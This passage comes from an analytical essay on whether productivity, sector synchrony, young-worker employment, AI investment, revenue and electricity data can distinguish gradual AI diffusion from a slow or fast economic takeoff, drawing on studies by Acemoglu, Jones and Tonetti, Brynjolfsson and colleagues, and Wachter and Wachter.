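gain in TFP = share of the economy's tasks that AI improves × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu used earlier estimates that AI could affect tasks worth about 20 percent of output, and that firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23 percent of these within ten years. Together, these imply that firms would use AI for tasks worth about 4.6 percent of output. Experiments with writing and customer support suggested that AI saved about 27 percent of labour costs, or about 14.4 percent of total costs. The productivity gain is then 0.046 × 0.144, or about 0.66 percent over ten years, which is a little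 under 0.07 percentage points a year. He considered even this too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have clear measures of success.

By the formula above, an increase of 0.07 points a year would take more than 1,200 years to detect in the quarterly figures. If Acemoglu is right, national productivity data will look the same as if AI had no effect.

His result depends more on the inputs than on the theorem. If AI could profitably do 40 percent of tasks and save 40 percent of their cost, the same multiplication would give a 16 percent gain over ten years, or about 1.5 points a year. The experiments behind his cost savings used chatbots from 2023 or earlier, and AI agents can now complete much longer pieces of work, so both inputs are probably too low for today's systems. The size of the gap depends on adoption, which has lagged well behind capability.

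The theorem is an approximation for small changes, so it becomes unreliable if AI takes over a large part of the economy. The calculation also leaves out new products and faster scientific research. Economists can use it to estimate the gain from using AI for a known set of tasks, but not to predict whether AI will start to improve itself or accelerate other inventions. A small estimate therefore supports expecting modest gains from the AI of the early 2020s, but is only weak evidence against a later takeoff.

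### Which paths the figures can separate

A slow takeoff would become visible in stages. Suppose AI adds half a point to productivity growth in the first year and the addition doubles every year. An observer who tests the average of each year's four quarters, with a standard deviation of 2 points, would have these chances of noticing:

| Year | Addition to growth | Chance of detection that year |
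|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 points | 13% |
| 2 | 1 point | 26% |
| 3 | 2 points | 64% |
| 4 | 4 points | 99% |

By the sixth year the addition would be 16 points, bringing growth close to the rate that doubles output in four years. The statistics would show the acceleration two or three years before growth became that fast. If the addition instead started at 0.1 points and grew tenfold each year, it would probably go unnoticed until the third year, when growth would already be ten points above normal.

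Even a clear measurement of 4 extra points of growth would not establish that a slow takeoff had begun. Gradual diffusion with an unusually short delay, or the rebound in a J-curve, could produce the same figure for a few years, but growth would keep rising only in a takeoff.

Falling employment could also make rising productivity a misleading sign of takeoff. If output grew by 2 percent while AI cut hours worked by 5 percent, output per hour would rise by more than 7 percent, even though the economy was growing at its usual pace. A milder version is already happening. The San Francisco Fed notes that the American economy grew by about 2.5 percent a year over the three years to early 2026 while employment growth slowed to near zero. Christiano's test concerns total output, so a rise in productivity counts towards a takeoff only if output accelerates too. By mid-2026 GDP was growing by 2.1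 percent a year, which Li describes as in line with its trend.

Productivity figures are least useful for distinguishing a future fast takeoff from gradual diffusion. For decades, the figures would look much the same whether AI produced a half-point gain, the tiny gain Acemoglu estimates or no gain, and a fast takeoff could follow any of these. Once the takeoff reached the wider economy, a single quarter's figure would probably be enough to detect it, about five weeks after the quarter ended. If output were doubling in a year, it would already have grown by roughly 25% by the time the Bureau published that figure.

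## Whether gains reach all industries together or one after another

National productivity growth of 2 percent can mean that every industry improved by 2 percent, or that a fifth of the economy improved by 10 percent and the rest not at all. Sector synchrony is the degree to which productivity rises across industries at the same time. It matters for takeoff because output cannot keep doubling for long if large parts of the economy do not improve.

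### Yeast and mushrooms

In a 1998 address to the American Economic Association, Arnold Harberger compared two ways in which productivity can grow. It can rise evenly across industries, like a loaf with yeast, or suddenly in industries that are hard to predict, like mushrooms coming up overnight. Harberger thought American growth looked more like mushrooms. A few industries made most of the gains in any period, and those industries often changed from one period to the next.

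Productivity can grow much faster in some industries than in others. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that total factor productivity grew by 12.8 percent a year in computer and electronics manufacturing from 1987 to 2017, but by only 1.7 percent a year in retailing and car making. At those rates, productivity rose about 47-fold in the computer industry and less than doubled in the other two.

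General purpose technologies have produced both patterns. The productivity surge of the 1920s looked widespread within American manufacturing but not across the whole economy, while the computer surge of the 1990s was more concentrated in particular industries.

### Measuring synchrony

The simplest measure is dispersion, the standard deviation of productivity growth across industries in a given year. If five equally large industries grow by 6, 3, 1, 1 and −1 percent, the average is 2 percent and the standard deviation is 2.4 points. Dispersion needs only one year of data, but it does not show whether industries tend to move together over time.

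For that, economists use a factor model, which splits each industry's growth into a shared part and a part of its own:

growth of industry i = λ_i × F + u_i

The common factor, F, has one value per quarter for all industries, and λ_i measures how strongly industry i responds to it. The remainder, u_i, is specific to the industry. Statisticians estimate F from movements that many industries share, so they don't have to decide in advance whether it represents oil prices, interest rates or AI.

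*Sectoral vs. Aggregate Shocks* (Foerster, Sarte and Watson, 2008) applied this method to the output of 117 American industrial sectors from 1972 to 2007. Two common factors explained about 90 percent of the quarterly variation in total industrial output, and a version with one factor gave similar results. After 1984, the same factors explained only 19 percent of the variation in the median sector.

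Both numbers can be right because changes specific to one sector mostly cancel out in the total. If one common factor explained 19 percent of the variation in each of 117 equally large sectors, it would explain about 96 percent of the variation in their total. The figure for the typical sector is therefore the better measure of synchrony. It was 41 percent before 1984, so sectors moved together more then.

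Industries can also move together without a common cause. If a steel plant shuts down, car makers may have to slow down too, and a simple factor model will attribute some of this to F. After allowing for such supply links, Foerster, Sarte and Watson first estimated that sector-specific shocks explained about 30 percent of the variation in total industrial output after 1984. The published version of their paper, *Sectoral versus Aggregate Shocks* (2011), raised the estimate to half.

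Changes specific to individual sectors matter even more over longer periods. *Aggregate Implications of Changing Sectoral Trends* (Foerster, Hornstein and colleagues, 2022) finds that they account for about three-quarters of the long-run changes in American GDP growth. It would therefore be ordinary for productivity growth to rise across most industries for a few quarters, but unusual for that rise to last for years.

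### Why slow industries hold back the total

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol explained why a fast-improving industry contributes less to overall productivity growth as it advances. A string quartet needs four players now, as it did in 1800, but musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere or they will find other work, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. People spend a growing share of their income on things that have not become easier to produce, and the slow industries count for more in average productivity growth. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

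The strength of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one product or task can replace another. When it is above 1, they are good substitutes, and when it is below 1, the scarcer one limits output. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, and productivity grows by 10 percent a year in industries that initially make up half of spending and does not grow in the others. Overall growth starts at about 5 percent a year, then falls to 2.8 percent after 20 years and 1.3 percent after 40, even though productivity in the fast industries still grows by 10 percent a year.

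The same reasoning applies to the tasks within an economy. If all tasks have equal weight and Y_i is the amount of task i that gets done, a standard formula for output is

output = (average of Y_i^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

where σ is the elasticity. When σ is 0.5, this simplifies to

output = 1 / (average of 1/Y_i)

If every Y_i starts at 1, output is also 1. If AI then supplies half the tasks in unlimited amounts, 1/Y_i falls to zero for those tasks, the average of 1/Y_i across all tasks falls to 0.5, and output only doubles. If AI supplies 95 percent of the tasks in unlimited amounts, the average falls to 0.05 and output rises 20-fold.

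| Share of tasks perfected | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 0.3 | Output, σ = 0.5, if displaced workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 80% | 5 | 2.0 | 25 |
| 95% | 20 | 3.6 | 400 |
| 99% | 100 | 7.2 | 10,000 |

Most of the gain comes from perfecting the last tasks. In the second column, output doubles when the share of perfected tasks rises from 90 to 95 percent, just as it does when the first half of all tasks are perfected. Output also depends heavily on whether displaced workers can do the remaining tasks, as the last column shows.

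Economists call such tasks weak links, because output depends most on the ones in shortest supply. Weak links alone don't determine whether a takeoff is slow or fast. If AI perfected another 10 percent of all tasks each year, with σ at 0.5 and the other tasks unchanged, the first one-year doubling of output would begin once AI had perfected 80 percent of tasks. Output would have tripled in the previous four years, so the takeoff would be slow by Christiano's test. If AI instead perfected 40 percent of all tasks each year, the first one-year doubling would begin after six months, when output had risen by a quarter, so the takeoff would be fast.

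### Weak-link models of growth

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used a task model of this kind in a 2019 study of AI and growth. In the model, growth can stay steady while automation continues indefinitely. In the example above, if firms perfect 2 percent of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2 percent a year. Aghion and his co-authors emphasised such bottlenecks, but they also showed that growth can become explosive if AI fully automates both goods production and research.

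Jones and Tonetti extend this work by letting machines and people improve at different rates. They estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation therefore raises growth mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve faster. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but existing machines had continued to improve, 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened.

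In the model, the elasticity between tasks is 0.3. Most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are between 0.3 and 0.7, and in the model the elasticity between tasks has to be lower than the one between capital and labour. The history of computers also supports a low value. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of business income that goes to owners of computing equipment has fallen from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If computing were a good substitute for other inputs, its share should have risen as it became abundant. This is weaker evidence about AI that can take over most of a worker's tasks, because earlier computers could not do that.

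Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future, with automation also speeding up research. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. The results depend on a rough estimate of when each task was automated. Jones and Tonetti obtained it by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and they call this measurement "heroic".

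Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will not accelerate until machines can do the vast majority of the weak-link tasks. He adds that weak links may bring the risks forward while they delay the benefits, because an attacker has to break only one link to do serious damage.

Critics mostly question the pace of automation and how much bottlenecks limit growth. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, because AI will automate work earlier than they assume. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to weak links. An AI that could do every task as well as a person would leave no weak links of this kind, whatever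 the elasticity. The models therefore can't rule out a fast takeoff without a separate argument that some tasks will stay hard to automate for a long time.

They do imply that a takeoff cannot stay confined to a few industries. Suppose industries that account for 30 percent of spending do not improve at all, and σ is 0.5. For total output to double in a year, the other industries would have to multiply their output by 3.5. The industries that had not improved would then account for 60 percent of spending, and total output could not double again until they improved or gained workers. Years of explosive growth therefore require nearly all industries to expand.

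### Productivity by exposure to AI

If AI is raising productivity, it should do so first in the industries where it can do the most work. Soto and colleagues tested this in a July 2026 note for the Federal Reserve by comparing output per hour in three groups of industries.

| AI exposure | Industries |
|---|---|
| High | Information, finance, professional and business services |
| Medium | Wholesale and retail trade, manufacturing, education and health services |
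| Low | Utilities, construction, leisure and hospitality, transportation and warehousing |

Productivity appears to have grown faster in the more exposed industries, but the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady. A constant gap is poor evidence of an AI effect, because industries such as information could have grown faster for other reasons long before generative AI. Soto and colleagues would take a widening gap as possible early evidence. The steady trends are consistent with Li's comparison of industries by how fast they adopted AI.

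The comparison could miss a real effect. Each group is broad, so a surge among software companies could disappear in the average for all exposed industries. If AI lowers a law firm's costs and the firm passes the savings on to clients, statisticians who infer its output from its revenue may understate the gain. AI's benefits can also appear in another industry, as when a builder buys better design services. In experiments, AI often speeds up a single task, which helps a firm little if its delays come from other steps.

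Small changes in the growth gap between high- and low-exposure industries would take a long time to detect. If the gap has a standard deviation of 4 points from quarter to quarter, which is an assumption, an observer using the same error rates as for national productivity would need about 25 years to detect a lasting increase of one point and about a year to detect one of five points.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

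Employment data are available sooner and cover occupations as well as industries. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for more than 26 million American workers. They follow a fixed set of firms that together employ 3.5 to 5 million people, and rank occupations by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models.

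The study found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at the firms it covered grew by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the less exposed ones. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

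Firms have mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. Employment declines are largest in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do a task outright. Where people more often use Claude to assist them, employment has been flat or rising. Pay has hardly adjusted so far.

The decline continues, though not at a steady pace. ADP Research found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 4.3 percent lower in June 2026 than a year earlier. Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that it was 3 percent lower in July, the 34th month of decline in a row. Among those aged 26 to 30, employment fell by 2.1 percent in highly exposed jobs and rose by 1.8 percent in the least exposed, so the pattern may be spreading to slightly older workers.

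The October 2026 update of Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* shows that, over the past year, employment among women aged 22 to 25 fell by 5.4 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 3.6 percent in the least exposed. Among men of the same age, it fell by 3.1 percent in the most exposed occupations and rose by 1.1 percent in the least exposed. AI should have little effect on the least exposed jobs, so the decline in those jobs among women suggests that something else is also reducing the hiring of young people.

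It is unclear how much of the gap is due to AI. Exposed occupations more often require a college degree, and the estimated gap between the most and least exposed occupations shrinks from 18 to 9 percent when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar levels of education. Graduates could be having a hard time for some other reason, or AI could be replacing the knowledge people acquire in college. Some differences between exposed and other occupations also appeared before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. According to the dashboard, non-AI factors probably caused the declines before 2024.

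The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), by the same team, reports that the discrepancy is mostly in education, health care and public administration. Part of it reflects recent changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey.

Other researchers have reached different conclusions, several of which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab summarises. The Budget Lab at Yale finds little relationship between exposure to AI and total employment. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard find the same age pattern in Denmark, but it is no stronger at firms that encourage AI use. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler attribute the drop in junior hiring to remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues add Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to their analysis, the gap narrows only from 18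 to 15 percent.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked at unemployment in the summer of 2026, when they thought AI use might first be common enough to matter. They found no significant increase among recent graduates compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. This does not directly contradict the payroll data, because graduates who can't get a job in an exposed occupation may take one in another occupation.

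Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would be small compared with what a takeoff requires. Workers aged 22 to 25 hold about 7 percent of the jobs in the sample, and a little over half of those were in the exposed occupations. The jobs missing after three and a half years therefore amount to slightly less than 1 percent of total employment. The gap grew by an average of 5.6 points a year until July 2025 and by about 4.4 points a year from then until June 2026. It is still widening, but not at the accelerating rate one would expect during a slow takeoff.

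### How synchrony should change on each path

If AI spreads gradually, productivity should rise in one industry after another, as each reorganises its work at its own pace. Earlier gains may be fading as later ones begin, so productivity growth stays poorly synchronised across industries for decades.

A slow takeoff could begin in the same way, with exposed industries pulling ahead and synchrony falling. Synchrony would then rise as AI spread to other industries, until most were growing much faster than before.

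Before a fast takeoff, the gains could be extremely concentrated in AI development, while statistics for the rest of the economy looked the same as they would under gradual diffusion. Once AI could do nearly every kind of work, or the barriers to its use fell, productivity would jump almost everywhere. Construction and other physical industries might lag for months or years while firms built robots. A long lag would limit total output and could prevent the one-year doubling.

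The table shows invented growth rates, in percent a year, for five industries of equal size. The last column is the standard deviation divided by the average.

| Situation | Software | Finance | Factories | Health care | Construction | Average | Relative dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual diffusion | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Slow takeoff, after AI has spread | 14 | 12 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 0.3 |
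| Fast takeoff, under way | 150 | 120 | 90 | 80 | 60 | 100 | 0.3 |
| Recovery from a recession | 5 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0.2 |

The standard deviation alone would be misleading. It is 2.4 points in the first row and 2.6 in the second, although growth is much more even in the slow takeoff.

The signature of a takeoff is growth that is both far above normal and shared by most industries, not a rise in synchrony alone. Such growth would be much more likely in a takeoff than under gradual diffusion, and how quickly it spread would help show whether the takeoff was slow or fast. Uneven growth at a normal average rate fits gradual diffusion, the start of a slow takeoff and the years before a fast one. The steady trends that Soto and colleagues found count mainly against a slow takeoff that is already well advanced.

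### Recessions and other common shocks

The most even growth in the table comes from a recovery. In a recession, demand falls in most industries at once, and firms keep some workers they do not fully need. When demand returns, output per hour can rise across the economy with no new technology. Changes in energy prices or interest rates can also affect many industries together. A factor model will include all of these effects in F.

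A takeoff should differ from a recovery in duration and size. Averages over several years remove much of the business cycle, though they delay detection. An observer can also check whether output has passed its earlier trend or is only returning to it, and whether the industries that gained most are those that use AI most. In the recovery shown in the table, factories gained more than software companies.

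Some economy-wide shocks hit industries unequally and can look like an effect of AI. Higher interest rates, for example, may have hurt technology companies more than hospitals. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by comparing occupations with similar exposure to interest rates, and the gap between AI-exposed and other occupations for young workers stayed at about 18 percent. A general slowdown in hiring could also produce the gap, because it harms people looking for their first job more than those who already have one, and AI-exposed occupations recruit more of their new workers straight from college. But a similar gap appears among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that do not require a degree, where AI-exposed and other occupations recruit in more similar ways, which is evidence against this explanation.

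## Investment in computing and the revenue behind it

Investment in computing changes earlier than productivity and hiring, which change only after firms put AI to work. A company that wants to sell AI services in 2028 has to order chips, buildings and electricity well before then. The large technology companies report their spending every quarter and usually announce plans for the year, so investment is one of the earliest economic indicators. However, it mainly measures what those companies expect from AI, and they may be wrong.

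### How much investment each path would justify

A computer is worth buying if it earns enough to cover its loss of value and the return investors require. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) assumes that AI equipment loses 25 percent of its value a year and that investors want a 15 percent return. Each dollar of equipment then has to earn about 40 cents a year after other costs. If AI becomes more productive, each computer earns more, and firms keep buying until an additional one again earns only about 40 cents a year per dollar spent.

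Wachter and Wachter run this reasoning backwards. They start from the spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle and calculate how much more productive AI would have to be to justify it. The five firms spent $155 billion in 2022, enough to maintain equipment worth $620 billion. If productivity rises by a factor m, the firms want m times as much equipment, and they also have to replace what wears out. Over four years, in billions of dollars,

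total investment = 620 × (1.75m − 0.75)

Actual and expected spending for 2024 to 2027 totals $2,452 billion, so m is about 2.7. The firms are investing as though the AI sector had become about 2.7 times as productive.

Wachter and Wachter assume a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. The table shows the three possible outcomes and the name they give each one.

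| Scenario | Further jumps | Extra US output from AI by 2030 | AI investment per year afterwards | Power capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 5% | $441 billion | 141 gigawatts |
| Transformative | 1 | 20% | $1,186 billion | 380 gigawatts |
| Singularity | 2 | 58% | $3,192 billion | 1,020 gigawatts |

Even the "singularity" falls short of a slow takeoff, in which output would double within four years. If all of the extra 58 percent arrived in that time, on top of ordinary growth, output would rise by about 75 percent.

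The same assumptions give rough figures for other paths. If owners of equipment receive a third of what the AI sector produces, doubling American output through AI would justify about $6.5 trillion of investment a year. Acemoglu's forecast, which amounts to about 1.2 percent more output after ten years, would justify only about $80 billion. The five firms' spending is forecast to be $755 billion in 2026, so they expect much more than Acemoglu does, but this is far below what an imminent doubling would justify.

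In the moderate scenario, investment eventually falls by about 60 percent from the $1,090 billion expected for 2027, because the firms have finished expanding and only replace old equipment. This would look like a bubble bursting, even though nobody had made a mistake. Whether spending keeps rising after 2027 is therefore more informative than its level in 2026.

### What GATE predicts

Epoch AI's GATE model gives a much higher figure for the optimal level of AI investment in 2025, which Potlogea and Ho report as $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI produce much of that value. Achieving full automation even a few years sooner is worth so much that the model's planner invests long before AI produces much. When Epoch AI released *GATE* in March 2025, it said the model's optimal investment was about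 50 times actual spending.

Actual spending has grown quickly since then, but the five firms' 2026 total is only about 3 percent of $25 trillion. Companies capture only part of AI's value, but allowing for this barely changes the model's result for 2025. If investors also see a 50 percent chance that AI can never automate more than 30 percent of tasks, the best level of investment falls to about 15 percent of world output, still far above actual spending. The model already includes the extra cost of building computing capacity quickly.

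Potlogea and Ho suggest that investors may also fear regulation or special taxes, know that physical work needs expensive robots, or simply find it hard to believe in something so unusual. They can't identify the main cause, and they accept that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. They still think the result is some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, leaving aside the harm AI might do.

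The gap is weak evidence of how likely investors think a takeoff is. Suppose they see a 10 percent chance of full automation and expect AI companies to keep a tenth of the $50 trillion if it happens. Expected revenue is then $500 billion a year, which makes investment of several hundred billion look reasonable. A 50 percent chance of automation and a fiftieth of the value give the same figure, so we can't infer the probability from spending without also knowing the share of the value investors expect companies to keep.

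### Spending and commitments in late 2026

Wachter and Wachter collected the five firms' capital expenditure, or spending on buildings and equipment, from company reports and forecasts.

| Year | Spending | Change | Relative to US output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | | 0.6% |
| 2023 | $150 billion | −3% | |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 51% | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 69% | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 98% | 2.4% |
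| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 44% | 3.4% |

The companies have since raised their plans. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts 2026 spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at $720–740 billion. In the third quarter the four spent more than $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, adds SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI, and gives a total of up to $828 billion. Fitzgerald thinks the four largest spenders will probably spend a trillion dollars together in 2027.

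These totals are an imperfect measure of AI investment in the United States. The companies also build abroad, and some of the spending is unrelated to AI. Soto and colleagues point out that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025, because the company also owns warehouses. But capital expenditure can also leave out the data centres that technology companies increasingly lease from others.

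As of October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to Bloomberg figures reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). About $1.3 trillion of this was for future leases, some lasting 30 years, and $1.9 trillion was for other orders. Alphabet's commitments had grown nearly eightfold in a year. The total includes some spending unrelated to data centres, and the companies count their commitments differently.

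A company that signs a 30-year lease shows more confidence than one that buys chips it will replace in five years. But lease lengths also depend on what landlords require, and a long lease doesn't indicate whether the tenant expects a takeoff or steady growth in demand.

### What the spending adds to growth

Investment counts as part of GDP, so a building boom can raise growth before AI has made anyone more productive. Imports reduce the effect. If an American company buys $100 million of servers made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100 million, and American GDP does not change.

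In their July 2026 note for the Federal Reserve, Soto and colleagues estimated the contribution after subtracting imports. They added up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers. Each category's contribution to annualised growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by four times its quarterly growth. If computer purchases are 2 percent of GDP and grow by 5 percent in a quarter, they contribute 0.4 percentage points.

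Official trade figures do not separate computers imported for businesses from those imported for households. Soto and colleagues therefore multiply computer imports by the share of capital goods in combined imports of capital and consumer goods. If computer imports are 1.5 percent of GDP and grow by 6 percent in the quarter, and the share is 60 percent, they subtract about 0.2 points, which removes half of the apparent contribution from computers.

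By one estimate, AI-related investment contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 through the first quarter of 2026, but the net effect varied widely. In quarters when imports rose sharply, they offset much of the investment. The estimate is rough because the national accounts have no separate entry for AI. The power category, for example, includes electrical work for ordinary factories.

Christiano's test uses world output, in which imports and exports cancel out, so it would include the full value of the servers. The five firms' spending is due to rise by about $370 billion in 2026, or roughly 0.3 percent of world output. That is a noticeable addition to annual growth of 3 percent, but tiny compared with the 19 percent annual growth needed to double output in four years.

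AI investment's contribution to GDP growth also depends on how fast the investment grows. If it rises from 2.4 to 3.4 percent of GDP in a year, it adds about a percentage point to growth before imports are subtracted. If it then stays at 3.4 percent of GDP, it adds only about a tenth of a point the next year. An investment boom can therefore resemble the first years of a slow takeoff, but growth will fall back unless customers produce more with the new computers.

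### Railways, electricity and telecoms

*AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on financing data centres, compares the peaks of four investment booms as shares of American output.

| Boom | Peak share of US output | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Electrification | 0.5% | A surge in factory productivity in the 1920s |
| Internet and telecoms | 1.1% | Bankruptcies from 2001, while productivity grew quickly until 2004 |
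| Railways | 2.2% | Financial panics and decades of steady growth |
| AI | 3.6% | |

The shares depend on what one includes. Wachter and Wachter, for instance, put the telecoms peak at about 1.5 percent. By either count, AI investment is larger than the telecoms boom and will probably pass the railways if it hasn't already.

Railways show that investors can lose money on a technology that transforms the economy. In 1873 the bank Jay Cooke & Company failed after it could not sell enough bonds for the Northern Pacific Railway, and the panic that followed led to a long depression. Companies kept building railways anyway. American output per person in 1910 was 2.8 times its 1850 level, which is growth of about 1.7 percent a year, according to Wachter and Wachter.

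The telecoms boom ended in a similar way. WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002, and much of the new optical fibre lay unused for years until demand caught up and later internet companies could use it cheaply. AI chips would be less useful than fibre after a crash. At 25 percent depreciation a year, equipment keeps about a third of its value after four years, although buildings and power connections last longer. Alphabet says about 35 percent of its technical investment in the third quarter of 2026 went to data centres and the rest to servers and networking equipment.

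None of the three earlier investment booms led to explosive growth. Three cases are a small sample, and none of those technologies could do most of the work that people do. Still, these precedents make heavy investment in AI unsurprising even if the technology spreads gradually.

### Telling a takeoff from a bubble

In a takeoff, customers would pay enough for AI to justify the investment. Anthropic's revenue rose 47 percent in the third quarter of 2026, to $17 billion, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). It had risen 144 percent the quarter before. The company also returned to an operating loss. Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in December that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

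Together the two companies were taking in about $120 billion a year. If each dollar of equipment has to earn 40 cents a year, the $755 billion invested in 2026 has to earn about $300 billion a year after running costs. If servers last six years, as Alphabet assumes, and buildings last 20, the requirement falls to about $210 billion. The gap is large, although the comparison is unfair in some ways, because much of the new equipment is not yet in use and the technology companies also earn money from other AI customers and from advertising.

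Revenue growth matters more than the present gap between spending and revenue. If Anthropic's revenue keeps growing by 47 percent a quarter, it will multiply by 4.7 in a year and pass $300 billion a year by late 2027. If its growth slows as OpenAI's reportedly has, the equipment will be much harder to pay for. The next few quarters of revenue should therefore be strong evidence about whether demand justifies the spending, although demand could be strong without a takeoff.

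According to *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, 2026), the research firm Gartner expects AI providers to spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and to earn at most $3.6 trillion from it by then. Investors could still recover their money, because equipment bought in 2029 will earn most of its revenue after 2030, but they depend on revenue continuing to rise. For businesses to pay the AI industry $1.2 trillion a year, labour's share of American income would have to fall by 4 percentage points, according to the asset manager PIMCO, if lower labour costs were AI's only benefit. That is almost as much as it fell between 2000 and 2010.

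Some of the expected revenue also comes from within the AI industry. Anthropic's filing listed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, equal to roughly 13 years of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. The companies that supply this computing count on Anthropic to keep growing, so their full order books are not independent evidence of demand from the rest of the economy.

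The use of existing chips is harder to inflate. If companies have built too much, older chips will sit idle and their rental price will fall faster than the cost of the same computation on new chips. If demand exceeds supply, customers will keep renting even old chips. The evidence from 2026 points more to shortage than to glut. Microsoft cut its spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, and Soto and colleagues report that memory chips have become a bottleneck. However, parts could also run short in a bubble, because companies racing to build would compete for them.

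Chip use can also fall because AI becomes more efficient. Meta expects to make its Muse model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If each task needed a tenth of the computing and customers gave AI five times as many tasks, they would use half as much computing. An observer would need to count tasks as well as chips to tell this from weak demand.

Debt is good evidence of financial risk but weak evidence about takeoff. Mills reports that borrowing now funds about a third of AI capital spending. Free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was negative in the third quarter at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. New AI-related debt fell from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September as lenders became more cautious. The yield on the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, rose above 15 percent. Companies would borrow heavily in a bubble, but also if they correctly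 expected enormous revenue. A shortage of credit could slow construction even if AI were about to transform the economy, just as one slowed railway construction in 1873.

Whether investment spreads beyond computing is more informative, because a slow takeoff would require factories, vehicles, robots and power lines as well as chips. Econbrowser's *Interest Sensitive and Insensitive Investment and the Two Speed Economy* (2026) shows that investment had not spread this way by the third quarter of 2026. American investment in information equipment and software was still growing steadily, but business investment excluding the AI-related categories was below its recent peak.

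High interest rates probably explain part of this divergence. For a long time, AI companies could pay for construction from their own profits, while other firms had to borrow. According to Econbrowser, AI investment should become more sensitive to interest rates as it relies more on debt. Still, a narrow boom is evidence that a slow takeoff is not already under way. It fits gradual diffusion, a bubble, or the years before a fast takeoff about equally well.

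Electricity use provides a physical check on financial reports, because utilities can measure how much power data centres draw. The moderate scenario's 141 gigawatts would be more than a quarter of the roughly 500 gigawatts the United States uses on average, while the singularity would need about twice the national total. According to Wachter and Wachter, RAND forecasts that data centres worldwide will need 235 gigawatts by 2030, and SpaceX attributes about 70 percent of that to AI. That share, about 165 gigawatts, is close to the moderate scenario. Wachter and Wachter convert spending to power by assuming that each gigawatt of capacity costs $12.5 billion. At $40 billion, another estimate they cite, the same spending would need less than a third as much power. Orders for power stations and grid connections well beyond what the moderate scenario requires would suggest that companies expect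 much faster growth, particularly if other industries were expanding too.

### Better algorithms on existing chips

A takeoff might not need much new investment, because the 10,000-fold increase in effective compute that Davidson expects between partial and full automation can come from better algorithms as well as more chips. If algorithms improved 10,000-fold, existing chips would be enough. If companies increased their computing power 16-fold, algorithms would still need to improve 625-fold.

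Potlogea and Ho note that some AI researchers expect something like a "software intelligence explosion", in which recursive self-improvement would proceed without many more chips or rapid economic growth. GATE effectively rules this out, because software in the model can improve that fast only if the whole economy grows by more than 1,000 percent a year. So the huge investment that comes before automation in GATE is partly a result of how Epoch AI built the model. The main objection to a software explosion is that researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so a shortage of computing could slow them.

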